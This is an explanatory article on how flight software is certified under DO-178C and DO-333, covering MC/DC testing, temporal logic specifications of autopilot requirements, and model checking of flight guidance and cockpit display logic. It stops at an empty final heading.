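# Formal verification and certification of aerospace software, and the role of formal specifications

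## How flight software is approved and what formal methods are

Formal verification is the use of mathematical analysis to show that a program, or a model of one, meets a precisely stated requirement in every case the analysis covers. Engineers use it alongside the older methods of review and testing on software that flies aircraft and spacecraft, where a single error can kill hundreds of people. Certification is an aviation authority's formal finding that an aircraft or its equipment meets the airworthiness rules. Authorities approve software only as part of the aircraft, engine or device that carries it. Formal specifications, which link verification and certification, are requirements written in a language with mathematically defined syntax and meaning, and a proof can show only that the software agrees with them.

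### Who approves aircraft software

Every state controls its own airspace, so it needs assurance that the aircraft there are fit to fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) provides that assurance in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) provides it in the European Union. When an authority accepts a manufacturer's design, it issues a type certificate. Each subassembly of the aircraft also needs approval, according to *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a guide from AdaCore, which sells compilers and proof tools. This system does not cover spacecraft, for which space agencies set their own rules.

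The American airworthiness regulations hardly mention software, except in the part on engines. The details are in DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, which was written jointly by two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. In Europe it is numbered ED-12C. The first DO-178 came out in 1981 and the current edition in 2011, according to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. Companion documents adapt it to particular techniques, including DO-333 for formal methods.

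DO-178C is guidance and has no legal force. Its standing comes from two matching documents that the FAA and EASA issued in 2017. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), usually cited as AC 20-115D, calls DO-178C "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance with the regulations. The circular is not mandatory, but an applicant who chooses to use it must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) is more explicit about alternatives. An alternative must give an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA must approve it for the particular product.

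Applicants can use an alternative method of compliance, but doing so is laborious, and most stay with the standard. Under the previous edition, DO-178B, Airbus wanted to replace some of its unit tests with mathematical proofs, which the text did not provide for. Moy and Ledinot (2013) recount in *Testing or Formal Verification* that the company worked with the authorities to have the proofs authorised as an alternative method.

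AC 20-115D is still active. Companies with sound DO-178B processes may keep using them for new software, but if those processes include formal methods, the FAA must already have accepted them on an earlier certified project. An FAA status report (2026) lists a successor, AC 20-115E, without a date and ties it to a planned supplement on commercial off-the-shelf and open-source software. The report lists no new edition of DO-178C. The supplement will cover less critical software first and the most critical software in a second release, due in 2027, according to RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 240 Aviation Software Standards* (2024). EUROCAE's *Report on plans for deliverables and future work* (2025) includes the joint committee's proposal for which documents in the DO-178C suite to update.

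### Software levels and objectives

The core of DO-178C is a list of objectives, which are results the developer must show evidence for. For example, the requirements must be accurate and consistent, and the source code must comply with the design. The developer chooses activities to meet each objective, describes them in a plan for the authority, and then produces the evidence.

The number of objectives that apply depends on the software level, a grade from A to E. Safety engineers assign this grade by considering the whole system, based on how a failure of the function would affect the aircraft and the people in it.

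| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew much less able to fly the aircraft | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: a slight effect, such as a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
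| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

"With independence" means that the person who verifies an item must not be its author. The number of objectives more than doubles from level D to level C, because the developer must now provide evidence about the detailed design and the code as well as the top-level requirements. Level A adds only two objectives to level B: a demanding measure of test coverage and a check on any compiler-generated machine code that has no counterpart in the source. Much of the extra rigour at level A comes from requiring an independent verifier for twelve more objectives than level B does.

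### One requirement, from the system to the machine code

Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025) developed a system for a drone to avoid other aircraft, as a level B case study, in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*. The project was an exercise in method, and they did not fully carry out the final integration phase.

The team began with system requirements based on an earlier NASA project. The drone has to detect traffic, track it, judge the risk of collision, rank the threats, and choose and command a manoeuvre. The team then derived high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, from the system requirements assigned to software. Two of them, HLR_008 and HLR_009, governed the response to a threat. The first draft of HLR_008 did not specify when a manoeuvre should start, and HLR_009 did not specify which of several threats took priority.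 The corrected version requires the software to start a manoeuvre for every detected threat unless a higher-priority threat overrides it.

Next comes the design, which consists of the software architecture and the low-level requirements. A low-level requirement is detailed enough for a programmer to write code from it directly. To carry the example further down, suppose that one of them reads: set the manoeuvre command to true exactly when the object is a threat, no other threat outranks it, and the conflict is still unresolved. A programmer could turn that into one line of source code:

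`command := threat and top_priority and unresolved;`

A compiler then translates the line into executable object code, the instructions that the aircraft's computer runs. Because the computer runs only this form of the program, the developer has to show that the object code satisfies the requirements. Evidence about the source code counts only if the developer also shows that it still holds after compilation.

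Traceability is the set of documented links, in both directions, between these layers and the tests. A reviewer can follow the links down to confirm that every requirement has code that implements it and a test that checks it, or up from any line of code to find the requirement it serves. A link does not guarantee quality, so DO-178C has separate objectives for compliance, accuracy and consistency. Zrelli and colleagues, for example, had traced each high-level requirement to its parent before they found the fault in HLR_008.

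Some requirements do not trace to a higher-level requirement. Design work almost always adds structure that nobody could have predicted from the top-level specification, and developers should record it as derived requirements. If they forget, testers will not know to test it.

### Testing and structural coverage

Under DO-178C, testers write test cases from the requirements, not from the code. Normal-range tests check the intended behaviour, such as whether the drone's software commands a manoeuvre when given a top-priority threat. Robustness tests check the response to abnormal inputs and conditions, such as a position report with an impossible value. An important aim of robustness tests is to find run-time errors, such as numeric overflow or a read beyond the end of an array.

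Testing every requirement still does not test the program thoroughly. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains why. It was written for DO-178B, but DO-178C kept the same three coverage measures. Two engineers can write different code for the same requirement. To detect a red traffic light, one may read the red lamp, while the other infers red from the absence of green and yellow. The tester may not know which version the program uses. Worse, the code may contain a function that no requirement mentions, and tests based on the requirements may never run it.

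Structural coverage analysis finds gaps in requirements-based testing. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise. Unexercised code points to a missing test, an inadequate requirement, or code that should not be there. The developer may not close the gap by writing a test from the code, since the expected result would then come from the code being tested.

The measure becomes stricter with the software level:

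- At levels A to C, the tests must execute every statement.
- At levels A and B, every decision (a true-or-false expression such as the one in the drone's code) must also come out both true and false.
- At level A, the tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Each condition inside a decision must be shown to change the outcome by itself.

The drone's line of code has three conditions. One test is enough to execute the statement. Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, make the decision come out both ways. Both would also pass if the programmer had typed `or` in place of `and`, or had left out two of the conditions altogether. MC/DC demands four tests:

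| Test | `threat` | `top_priority` | `unresolved` | Required `command` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | true | false |
| 3 | true | false | true | false |
| 4 | true | true | false | false |

Only `threat` changes between tests 1 and 2, and the command changes with it, so `threat` independently affects the command. Tests 3 and 4 show the same for the other two conditions. If the programmer had forgotten `unresolved`, test 4 would expose the mistake, because the program would keep commanding a manoeuvre after the conflict was over.

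MC/DC generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* inputs, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For three inputs, that minimum is four tests instead of eight. For 36 inputs, it is 37 instead of about 69 billion, which would take almost 22 years at a hundred tests a second. Decisions of that size are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues report some 20,000 logical expressions in level A software from five airborne units, of which about four in five had a single condition and two had 36 or more. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, describes a survey in which many developers still called the MC/DC requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

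Tests that achieve full MC/DC also leave much of a program's behavior unchecked. Suppose a requirement is to check whether a number is at most 5,000. Tests with −30,000 and 30,000 satisfy MC/DC, but both would pass even if the programmer had typed 4,000 by mistake. A careful tester adds cases near the boundary, but the range of possible values is far too large to test in full.

### Why industry looked beyond testing

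The test-based regime has worked, judging by its record. In 2013, Moy and Ledinot reported no deaths from faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. This excludes deaths from software that correctly implements a bad requirement, and they add that errors in fielded systems tend to be in the requirements rather than the code.

Projects could spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work, according to a NASA call for research proposals cited by Moy and Ledinot. Avionics software was also growing so complex that many engineers doubted testing would remain sufficient. The industry therefore considered other means of verification during the revision that led to DO-178C, and DO-333 was one result.

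### What counts as a formal method

DO-333 defines a formal method as "a formal model combined with a formal analysis". The model's syntax and semantics must be defined mathematically, so that it has exactly one meaning. The model may be an abstract description of the requirements or design, or the source code itself if the programming language is precise enough. The analysis must be sound, which means that it never reports a property as true when the property is false. A sound analysis may still raise false alarms about a correct program.

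An exercise of this kind revealed the fault in HLR_008. Zrelli and colleagues modelled their high-level requirements in Alloy, a specification language based on logic, and used its analyser to search for a case in which the software recognised a threat but did nothing about it. The analyser found one, but found none after the team rewrote the requirements. The team took this as confirmation that the requirements met several DO-178C objectives. That conclusion is somewhat generous, because Alloy searches exhaustively only up to a size the user sets, in this case five objects of each kind, and it reported that the assertion "may be valid".

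DO-333 covers three families of formal analysis:

- **Deductive proof** derives, by logical rules, that a program or model meets its specification. For source code the engineer usually writes a contract for each function, stating what must hold before it runs and what will hold afterwards.
- **Model checking** is an automatic search of all reachable states of a model for a violation of a property. If there is one, the tool returns a counterexample, a sequence of states that leads to the failure. The number of states can outgrow any computer.
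- **Abstract interpretation** over-approximates all the values a program can compute, in order to show that certain errors, such as overflow, cannot occur. If the approximation is too coarse, false alarms bury the useful results.

Deductive proof was the first of the three families to be used in avionics. According to Military Embedded Systems, John Rushby's 1993 guidance for the FAA concentrated on it, and the other two became attractive later, as automation and computing power improved. In a study commissioned by NASA, Boeing and Rockwell Collins applied all three to the same design, a dual-channel flight guidance system. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* presents the work as an illustration of the evidence each family can produce, not as a complete certification effort.

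Each family of formal methods needs a property to check. Some properties, such as freedom from overflow or from reads beyond an array, are the same for every program, so the tool can supply them. A rule such as "start a manoeuvre for every threat that no other threat outranks" is specific to the program, so an engineer has to write it in a formal language.

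## Writing a requirement in temporal logic

Many rules for flight software concern the order and timing of events. For example, a warning must follow a fault, or a mode must last until the pilot ends it. Engineers usually write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators like "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. The philosopher Arthur Prior introduced temporal operators, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic*, and computer scientists later adopted them to describe programs. Aerospace engineers mostly use linear temporal logic (LTL).

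### Traces and operators

An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, which is a sequence of system states over time. Its basic parts are atomic propositions, statements such as "the landing gear is down" that are true or false in each state. The connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then") combine propositions within one state. Temporal operators relate a state to the ones after it. The table shows the five main temporal operators, using two propositions about a landing.

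| Formula | When it is true | A trace that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| `X gear_down` (next) | The gear is down at the next step | Gear up, then down |
| `F gear_down` (eventually) | The gear is down now or at some later step | Gear up for three steps, then down |
| `G gear_down` (always) | The gear is down now and at every later step | Gear down for ever |
| `¬touchdown U gear_down` (until) | The gear comes down at some step, and there is no touchdown before that step | Airborne with gear up, airborne with gear down, touchdown |
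| `¬touchdown W gear_down` (weak until) | As for until, or else there is never a touchdown | Airborne with gear up for ever |

A formula describes the trace from its first step. For a rule to apply throughout a flight, the engineer has to put it inside the operator `G`, which is easy to forget. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists sample translations from earlier research, one of which turns "If a holds then c is true until b" into `a → (c U b)`. This formula imposes no requirement if `a` first becomes true at step 2.

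Translating "until" as `U` can also make a formula stricter than intended. Another of the samples requires a traffic light to stay red until it turns yellow, and its translation is `G(red → red U yellow)`. A light that stays red forever violates this formula, because `U` requires yellow to come eventually. The English sentence may not have been intended to require that. Weak until removes this requirement, with `p W q` short for `(p U q) ∨ G p`.

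### Safety, liveness and time bounds

Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) defines both exactly. Every trace that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, which is a finite initial segment that cannot be extended to a trace satisfying the property. For a liveness property, every finite trace can be extended to one that satisfies the property.

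Of the landing formulas, `¬touchdown W gear_down` is a safety property, because once the aircraft has touched down with its gear up, nothing later can undo the violation. `F gear_down` is a liveness property, because as long as the gear is up, it could still come down later. `¬touchdown U gear_down` combines the two.

No test can refute a liveness property, since every test stops after finitely many steps. Liveness also sets no time limit, so landing gear that comes down too late for landing still satisfies `F gear_down`. Aircraft requirements therefore often need a deadline, which engineers write as a bound on the operator. For example, `F[0,2] stable` means that the system is stable now or within two steps. With a deadline, any violation is visible by a known step, so the property becomes a safety property.

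Metric temporal logic is LTL with time bounds. An example in the course notes *Temporal logics* requires a green light between 1 and 10 time units after a pedestrian presses a button. If time advances in equal steps, a bound is only an abbreviation, so `F[0,2] stable` means the same as `stable ∨ X stable ∨ X X stable`. Longer bounds quickly become impractical to write out without it. One satellite requirement in Ma and colleagues' study depends on rotation staying below 0.15 degrees per second for 44.8 seconds, which is 350 of the software's 128-millisecond cycles.

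### Past-time formulas and branching time

Each of the main operators has a past-time counterpart: `Y` (yesterday) for `X`, `O` (once) for `F`, `H` (historically) for `G`, and `S` (since) for `U`. As Mavridou explains in *Formalizing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET*, a future-time formula has to hold at the first state of an execution and a past-time formula at the last. Many rules can be written in either form. For example, `G(alarm → X light)` requires a light one step after every alarm. The past-time version, `H(Y alarm → light)`, is evaluated at the end of the execution and requires a light at every step that came just after an alarm.

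Past-time formulas suit software that monitors a running system, because a monitor can only use what has already happened. The monitor does not need to store the whole history. In *Bridging the Gap Between Requirements and Model Analysis*, Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues compute `O p` from a single remembered value. `O p` is true if `p` is true now or if `O p` was true one step ago.

LTL treats each trace separately, and a program satisfies a formula if all its traces do. Branching-time logics instead describe the tree of possible futures from each state. In computation tree logic (CTL), every temporal operator follows either `A` (on all paths) or `E` (on some path). For example, `AG EF standby` could mean that from every state the autopilot can reach, the pilot still has some way to take control.

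LTL cannot express `EF`, the possibility of reaching a state, and CTL cannot express the LTL formula `FG p`, which means that `p` eventually becomes true and stays true. Neither logic contains the other, according to lecture slides from UNSW. A larger logic, CTL*, contains both. In a TU Graz exercise (2023) about a robot that moves between places A and C, the formula `E(GF a ∧ FG ¬c)` means that on some path the robot visits A infinitely often but C only finitely often. LTL suits most aircraft requirements because "shall" means on every flight.

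### Three readings of a pull-up requirement

In 2016 Lockheed Martin Aeronautics presented ten challenge problems for formal-methods tools. Each consists of requirements in plain English and a model in Simulink, a graphical tool for designing control systems. One problem involves an autopilot that works with an independent sensor to keep an aircraft safe near obstacles. Under its first requirement, exceeding sensor limits "shall latch an autopilot pullup" if the pilot is not in control and the system is supported and free of failures.

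The model has a signal for each part of this condition, and `standby` means that the pilot is in control. Let `c` stand for the whole condition:

`c = limits ∧ ¬standby ∧ supported ∧ ¬apfail`

The requirement could then mean any of the following:

- **Same step:** `G(c → pullup)`. The pull-up is on at every step where `c` holds.
- **Next step:** `G(c → X pullup)`. The pull-up is on one step after every step where `c` holds.
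- **Latching:** `G(c → X(pullup W standby))`. The pull-up comes on one step after `c` and stays on until the pilot takes control, or for ever if the pilot never does.

Now consider a trace in which the sensor exceeds its limits for a single step:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| `c` | true | false | false |
| `pullup` | false | true | false |
| `standby` | false | false | false |

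The same-step formula fails at step 1, where `c` is true and `pullup` is false. The latching formula fails at step 3, where the pull-up ends although the pilot has not taken control. The trace satisfies only the next-step formula. If the software runs ten times a second, the aircraft would get a pull-up command lasting a tenth of a second.

Some traces satisfy the latching formula but violate the next-step formula, so the latching formula is not simply a stricter version. This happens, for example, if the pilot takes control at step 2 and the pull-up never comes on.

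An electronic latch holds its output after the signal that set it has gone, so the word "latch" suggests that the pull-up should last longer than one step. The word does not specify when the pull-up starts or what ends it. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, call the phrase ambiguous on both points. The translation they offer as plausible starts the pull-up at the next step but does not specify how long it lasts, so it would accept the trace above.

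Using `standby` to end the pull-up is also a guess, because the English sentence does not mention a release. This choice is awkward because the latching formula still requires the pull-up to continue if the autopilot fails at step 3. Bourbouh (2019), in slides also titled *Bridging the Gap Between Requirements and Model Analysis*, asks whether the autopilot has to stay active while the pull-up is latched, and each answer gives a different formula.

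Mavridou and colleagues used a model checker to test two readings of the requirement against Lockheed Martin's model, but the model violated both, so it did not settle which was intended. The first reading requires the pull-up in the same step that the sensor exceeds its limits. The second requires it one step later, provided the other conditions hold at both steps. In the counterexample to the second reading, the pull-up came the first time the sensor exceeded its limits but not the second time.

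The team simulated the model and found that it latches a pull-up only if the sensor exceeded its limits at the previous step but not at any of the three steps before that. They narrowed the requirement to match, and the model checker proved the narrower version. The proof is good evidence of what the model does, but someone who knows the aircraft still has to decide whether the autopilot should skip a pull-up when two alarms come close together.

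### While a condition holds, or when it becomes true

Words such as "if" and "when" are also ambiguous. In *Let's speak FRETish*, Mavridou asks about several of the same autopilot's requirements, "Every time these conditions hold or only when they become true?"

Suppose `c` holds at steps 1, 2 and 3, and the pull-up is on only at step 2. The next-step formula rejects this trace, because it also requires a pull-up at steps 3 and 4. If only the moment when `c` becomes true counts, the trace is acceptable, since that happens once, at step 1. Logicians can express that moment with a past-time operator:

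`c ∧ (Y ¬c ∨ first)`

Here `first` is true only at the first step of the trace. The formula is true when `c` holds at the current step and either that step is the first or `c` did not hold at the previous step.

The choice makes no difference with the latching formula. Because `c` includes `¬standby`, the pilot cannot release the latch while `c` holds, so a pull-up triggered by the first step of `c` is still on after the last step.

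*The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (Mavridou, Bourbouh et al., 2020) describes a problem with an autopilot requirement. If the aircraft is rolled by more than 30 degrees when roll-hold mode engages, the autopilot must set its reference to 30 degrees in the same direction. The team wrote this rule with "if" in FRET, NASA's tool for translating restricted English into temporal logic. FRET treated "if" as a trigger, so when the team simulated a condition that held for two steps in a row, the rule required a response only at the first step.

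The rule was rewritten as an implication that always applies, in order to require a response at every step where the condition held. It was later changed to apply only at the step where the aircraft enters roll-hold mode. This version is the closest to the original wording, "at the time of roll hold mode engagement".

### What counts as the next step

`X` is meaningful only if a step is clearly defined. Flight control software typically runs in fixed cycles. In each cycle, it reads its sensors, computes, writes its outputs and waits for a timer to start the next one. In the satellite software that Ma and colleagues studied, `X` refers to the state one cycle later, after 128 milliseconds. They consider the operator "fully safe and deterministic" in software of this kind.

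In an asynchronous system, several processes run at their own pace, and the next event anywhere in the system produces the next state. If a maintenance process writes a log entry between the sensor's alarm and the autopilot's response, the entry takes up a step, so `G(c → X pullup)` fails even though the autopilot reacted just as quickly as before. Formulas that use only `F`, `G`, `U` and `W`, without time bounds, do not have this problem, because repeating a state any finite number of times does not change whether they are true. Specifications for asynchronous systems are therefore safer when they use these operators for the order of events and give deadlines in seconds.

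Even in software with fixed cycles, `X` ties a requirement to the length of the cycle. If a later version of the satellite software ran every 64 milliseconds, each "next" in its specification would set a deadline half as long, though the formulas had not changed.

### Requirements that hold vacuously

An implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false. All three pull-up formulas therefore hold on any trace where `c` is never true, whatever the pull-up does. This is the right result for an uneventful flight, but it is misleading if `c` cannot become true on any trace, for example because someone connected `supported` to a signal that is always false. A model checker would then correctly report that the model satisfies the requirement, but the engineer would learn nothing about the pull-up from the result.

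Mavridou and colleagues found a problem of this kind in another of the Lockheed Martin models, a simulation of a DeHavilland Beaver light aircraft with an autopilot. The model could never enter one of its modes, so a requirement that applies only in that mode is "trivially true". Their way of investigating failed requirements carries a similar risk, because they often added conditions to the left-hand side of an implication until the model satisfied it. Each added condition leaves fewer situations in which the requirement applies, and too many conditions may leave no such situations.

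An engineer can guard against this by also checking whether the model can ever reach a state where `c` holds, which is written `EF c` in CTL. LTL cannot express this property, so an engineer using LTL checks its negation, `G ¬c`. If that check fails, the counterexample is a trace in which `c` occurs, and the engineer can inspect what the pull-up does next. If the tool proves `G ¬c`, the earlier proof was vacuous.

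## Model checking of flight control logic

Model checking works best on the parts of flight software that make decisions, such as which autopilot mode is active, which screen shows which data, or which of three sensors to trust. Many of the best-documented industrial results come from studies that Rockwell Collins, an American avionics manufacturer, ran with NASA, the University of Minnesota and the US Air Force between the late 1990s and 2010.

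### Searching every reachable state

A flight guidance system computes steering commands, and its flight director displays them to the pilot. A much simplified model of one needs only three true-or-false variables. `fd` means that the flight director is on, `roll` that the default roll mode is active, and `hdg` that the mode for steering to a chosen heading is active. The pilot has two buttons:

- **FD** turns the flight director on and activates roll mode, leaving `hdg` as it was. If the flight director is already on, the button turns it off and clears both modes.
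- **HDG** activates heading mode and clears roll mode, or does the reverse if heading mode is already active. It has no effect while the flight director is off.

A state is one assignment of values to the variables, so this model has eight possible states. A transition is a step from one state to the next, here caused by pressing a button. The property to check is that the two modes are never active together, written `G ¬(roll ∧ hdg)`.

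The model checker starts from the initial state, with everything off, and follows every transition:

1. From "everything off", FD leads to a new state, "on in roll mode". HDG changes nothing.
2. From "on in roll mode", HDG leads to another new state, "on in heading mode". FD leads back to "everything off".
3. From "on in heading mode", both buttons lead to states that the search has already visited, so it stops.

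The reachable set therefore contains three of the eight states. Neither button can bring the model into a state with both modes active, so the property holds. A pilot could press the buttons in infinitely many sequences, but the model would always stay within these three states.

Now suppose the designer forgot to make HDG clear roll mode. The search reaches a bad state after two presses, and the tool returns the path to it as a counterexample:

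| Step | Button pressed | `fd` | `roll` | `hdg` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | false | false | false |
| 2 | FD | true | true | false |
| 3 | HDG | true | true | true |

Miller, Whalen and Cofer (2010), in *Software Model Checking Takes Off*, give a similar example with a microwave oven that must never cook with its door open. In the counterexample, someone opens the door at step 3 and the oven keeps cooking. Two transitions were possible at that step, counting down the cooking time or suspending cooking, and the designer had given the countdown higher priority. Swapping the priorities fixed the fault. Counterexamples from their production models were also rarely longer than a few steps.

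### Explicit and symbolic search

Explicit-state model checkers store each visited state separately, as in the search above, so their memory use grows with the number of states. The best known is SPIN, which NASA has also used on spacecraft software.

Symbolic model checkers, such as NuSMV, store a formula that describes a set of states. For the flight director, the reachable states are those in which either everything is off, or the flight director is on with exactly one mode active. The tool computes all the successors of a set in one operation, adds them to the set, and repeats until the set stops growing.

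NuSMV can represent these formulas as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), graphs that test one variable at a time and merge identical branches. In a model with 100 true-or-false variables, `fd` is true in 2⁹⁹ states, but the diagram for that set contains only one test. Miller and colleagues used NuSMV on models with more than 10¹²⁰ reachable states.

Binary decision diagrams (BDDs) are much less compact for arithmetic. The BDD for the product of two numbers grows exponentially with the number of bits, so BDD-based search suits modes and switches far better than control equations.

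### Proof by induction

Other model checkers, such as Prover, SAL and Kind 2, avoid computing the reachable set. They rely on a solver, a program that determines whether any values of the variables make a formula true. To prove that a property always holds, the tool checks two things:

- The property holds in the initial state.
- Every transition from a state where the property holds leads to another state where it holds.

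If both checks succeed, the property holds in every reachable state. Because the solver works on formulas instead of listing states, the variables can be real numbers, which have infinitely many possible values.

This method fails at first on the flight director, even in the correct version. The initial state satisfies the property, but the second check covers every state that satisfies it, including states the model can never reach. In one such state, the flight director is off and heading mode is active. The property holds there because roll mode and heading mode are not both active. Pressing FD then activates roll mode and leaves heading mode active, which violates the property.

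The remedy is to add an invariant, a statement that holds in every reachable state and rules out the troublesome one:

`¬fd → (¬roll ∧ ¬hdg)`

This invariant means that no mode is active while the flight director is off. Induction proves it without extra assumptions, because the model starts with both modes off, FD clears both modes when it turns the flight director off, and HDG does nothing while it is off. The original proof succeeds once the invariant is assumed. FD can then turn the flight director on only from a state with no active mode, so it leaves only roll mode active. HDG leaves exactly one mode active when the flight director is on.

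In *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis*, Miller and Potts (1999) needed the same step for a more realistic flight guidance system. They used PVS, a theorem prover that a person guides. To prove that at most one lateral mode is ever active, they first had to prove that some lateral mode is active exactly when the flight director is on.

Many tools also try *k*-induction, which assumes that the property held for several steps in a row. That alone would not help with the flight director, because pressing HDG in the troublesome state changes nothing, and the model could stay there for any number of steps before someone pressed FD. The tool would also have to exclude sequences that repeat a state. Kind 2 searches for invariants automatically, but if that search fails, the engineer has to supply one. This makes solver-based tools harder for ordinary developers to use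 than NuSMV.

### Why synchronous design models suit the method

Engineers often generate flight code from block diagrams drawn in Simulink or SCADE, a similar commercial tool. These models are synchronous, meaning that they complete each step as a single action that no other event can interrupt, like software that runs in fixed cycles. By contrast, two asynchronous components that each take ten internal steps can interleave in 184,756 orders, and a model checker may have to deal with the intermediate states of all of them.

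Lustre is a language that expresses synchronous models as equations. In Lustre, the flight director's on-off variable could be written as:

`fd = false -> if fd_button then not pre fd else pre fd;`

The part before the arrow gives the value at the first step, and `pre fd` is the value of `fd` one step earlier. Each computed variable has exactly one equation, so the equations already define the transitions that a model checker needs.

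Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built a translator that converts Simulink and SCADE models into Lustre, and then into the input languages of NuSMV, Prover and other tools. It rejects any Simulink construct that has no unambiguous meaning in Lustre. It also removes redundant variables, and such optimisations cut NuSMV's time on one model from over 29 hours to less than a second.

The main benefit of automatic translation was that nobody had to write and maintain a second model. Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes an earlier project to verify part of a microprocessor, in which engineers spent more than 2,200 hours writing and reviewing formal specifications by hand. With the translator, developers could rerun every check after each design change. Miller and colleagues found that for models made up mostly of true-or-false values and short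 lists of modes, developers usually needed only a day of training and some continued mentoring.

### Looking for mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when pilots misunderstand what the automation is doing. Miller and Potts cite a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that found 184 such incidents in NASA's safety reporting database. They looked for possible causes in the mode logic of a hypothetical but realistic flight guidance system. One possible cause is an ignored input, which they defined as a pilot action that changes no mode.

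They tried to prove that the system had no ignored inputs, expecting the proof to fail. They found seven ignored inputs through the cases that PVS could not prove. For example, turning the wheel that sets pitch or vertical speed changes no mode while the flight director is off. An ignored input is not necessarily a design fault, so pilots and human-factors experts still have to judge each case.

Lüttgen and Carreno (1999), in *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking*, repeated the analysis with three model checkers: SPIN, SMV (the predecessor of NuSMV) and Murphi, another explicit-state tool. The mode logic had 242 reachable states and 14 possible events, which gives 3,388 transitions. Each tool searched them all in two seconds or less. One of the properties was that the vertical-speed switch always turns its mode on if the mode is off:

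`AG((vs_off ∧ vs_switch) → AX vs_on)`

SMV could directly check properties that relate one state to the next. SPIN's version of LTL had no "next" operator, and Murphi could check only one state at a time, so for those tools the model had to store the previous value of every mode, which doubled the number of mode variables.

The model checkers returned a trace for each violation, which Lüttgen and Carreno found easier to interpret than a failed proof in PVS. They also found that the PVS study's list of ignored inputs wrongly included some situations in which the system did respond.

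Rockwell Collins then checked a fuller flight guidance system, with five lateral and seven vertical modes and a duplicate unit on the other side of the cockpit. In *Software Safety Analysis of a Flight Guidance System*, Tribble, Miller and Lempia (2004) derived 293 safety properties from a study of possible hazards and verified all of them with NuSMV after correcting the faults it exposed. The DO-333 case studies later used a similar dual-channel design.

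Many of the faults were minor, but some could have gone unnoticed until late in development. A common one involved two inputs arriving at once, for example when the pilot and copilot pressed different switches. The model could then end up with two modes active, or none. The team gave each input a priority, so the system would process only the most urgent one. NuSMV also showed which inputs the system could safely process together, and the team says it would not have allowed any such combinations without that proof.

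The counterexamples also changed the requirements. One requirement was that pressing the heading switch selects heading mode. This was false if a higher-priority input arrived at the same time, or if the other side's unit was in control and missed the switch press. The team added both exceptions to the English text, and by the end had revised almost all of the original requirements.

### State explosion

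Each additional true-or-false variable doubles the number of possible states, and each additional numeric variable multiplies it by the number of values that variable can take. The microwave oven has three modes and three on-off inputs, which make 24 combinations. It also has two integers between 0 and 639. Multiplying 24 by 640 twice gives 9.8 million states, the figure that Miller and colleagues report. If the two integers had 32 bits each, the oven would have about 4 × 10²⁰ states.

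This growth is called state explosion, and it depends strongly on how an engineer builds the model. A NASA contractor tried to check a variant of the flight guidance logic in SPIN before Lüttgen and Carreno did, but the state space was too large to search. Lüttgen and Carreno suspect that this was mainly because of how the contractor built the model.

Tribble and colleagues added modes and functions to their system in stages. The first few versions took seconds to check and the next took about a minute, but the one after that took several hours. An improved translator cut this to about four minutes, and the complete system then took about an hour. While debugging, the team checked the lateral and vertical modes separately to get answers in seconds. They later verified every property on the full model, in case the parts interacted in unexpected ways.

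They also replaced some numerical comparisons, such as whether the altitude is above 18,000 feet, with true-or-false inputs. The model checker tries both values at every step, so it also explores sequences that no real aircraft could produce. A proof that the model never reaches a bad state still holds for the real altitude, but a counterexample may describe an impossible flight. Someone must verify separately that the software makes the comparison correctly.

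The team recommended model checking for systems with fewer than 10²⁰ states. That limit soon proved too low for symbolic search, whose performance depends more on the kinds of variables in a model than on the number of states.

### The ADGS-2100 window manager

The ADGS-2100 is a Rockwell Collins cockpit display system for airliners. Its window manager routes information to the screens. If a component fails, the window manager identifies the most critical information and routes it from a working source to a working screen, so an error in its logic could deprive the crew of data they need to fly.

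The Simulink model of the window manager contained 16,117 basic blocks but used only true-or-false values and short lists of options. The team divided it into five components and checked each with NuSMV. The smallest had 9.8 × 10⁹ reachable states and the largest 1.5 × 10³⁷. Miller and colleagues report that the team checked 563 properties and corrected 98 errors in early versions of the model. Cofer, Whalen and Miller report 593 properties and the same number of errors. By the end of the project, the product's own developers were running the checks after every design change.

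These figures do not show how many of the 98 errors testing would have caught later, but a smaller Rockwell Collins study gives some indication. Formal verification of the mode logic in the FCS 5000, a flight control system for business and regional jets, found 26 errors, 17 of them by model checking. According to Miller, the product's engineers judged that testing and inspection could have missed 13 of those 17 and would probably have missed one more.

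### Model checkers against testers

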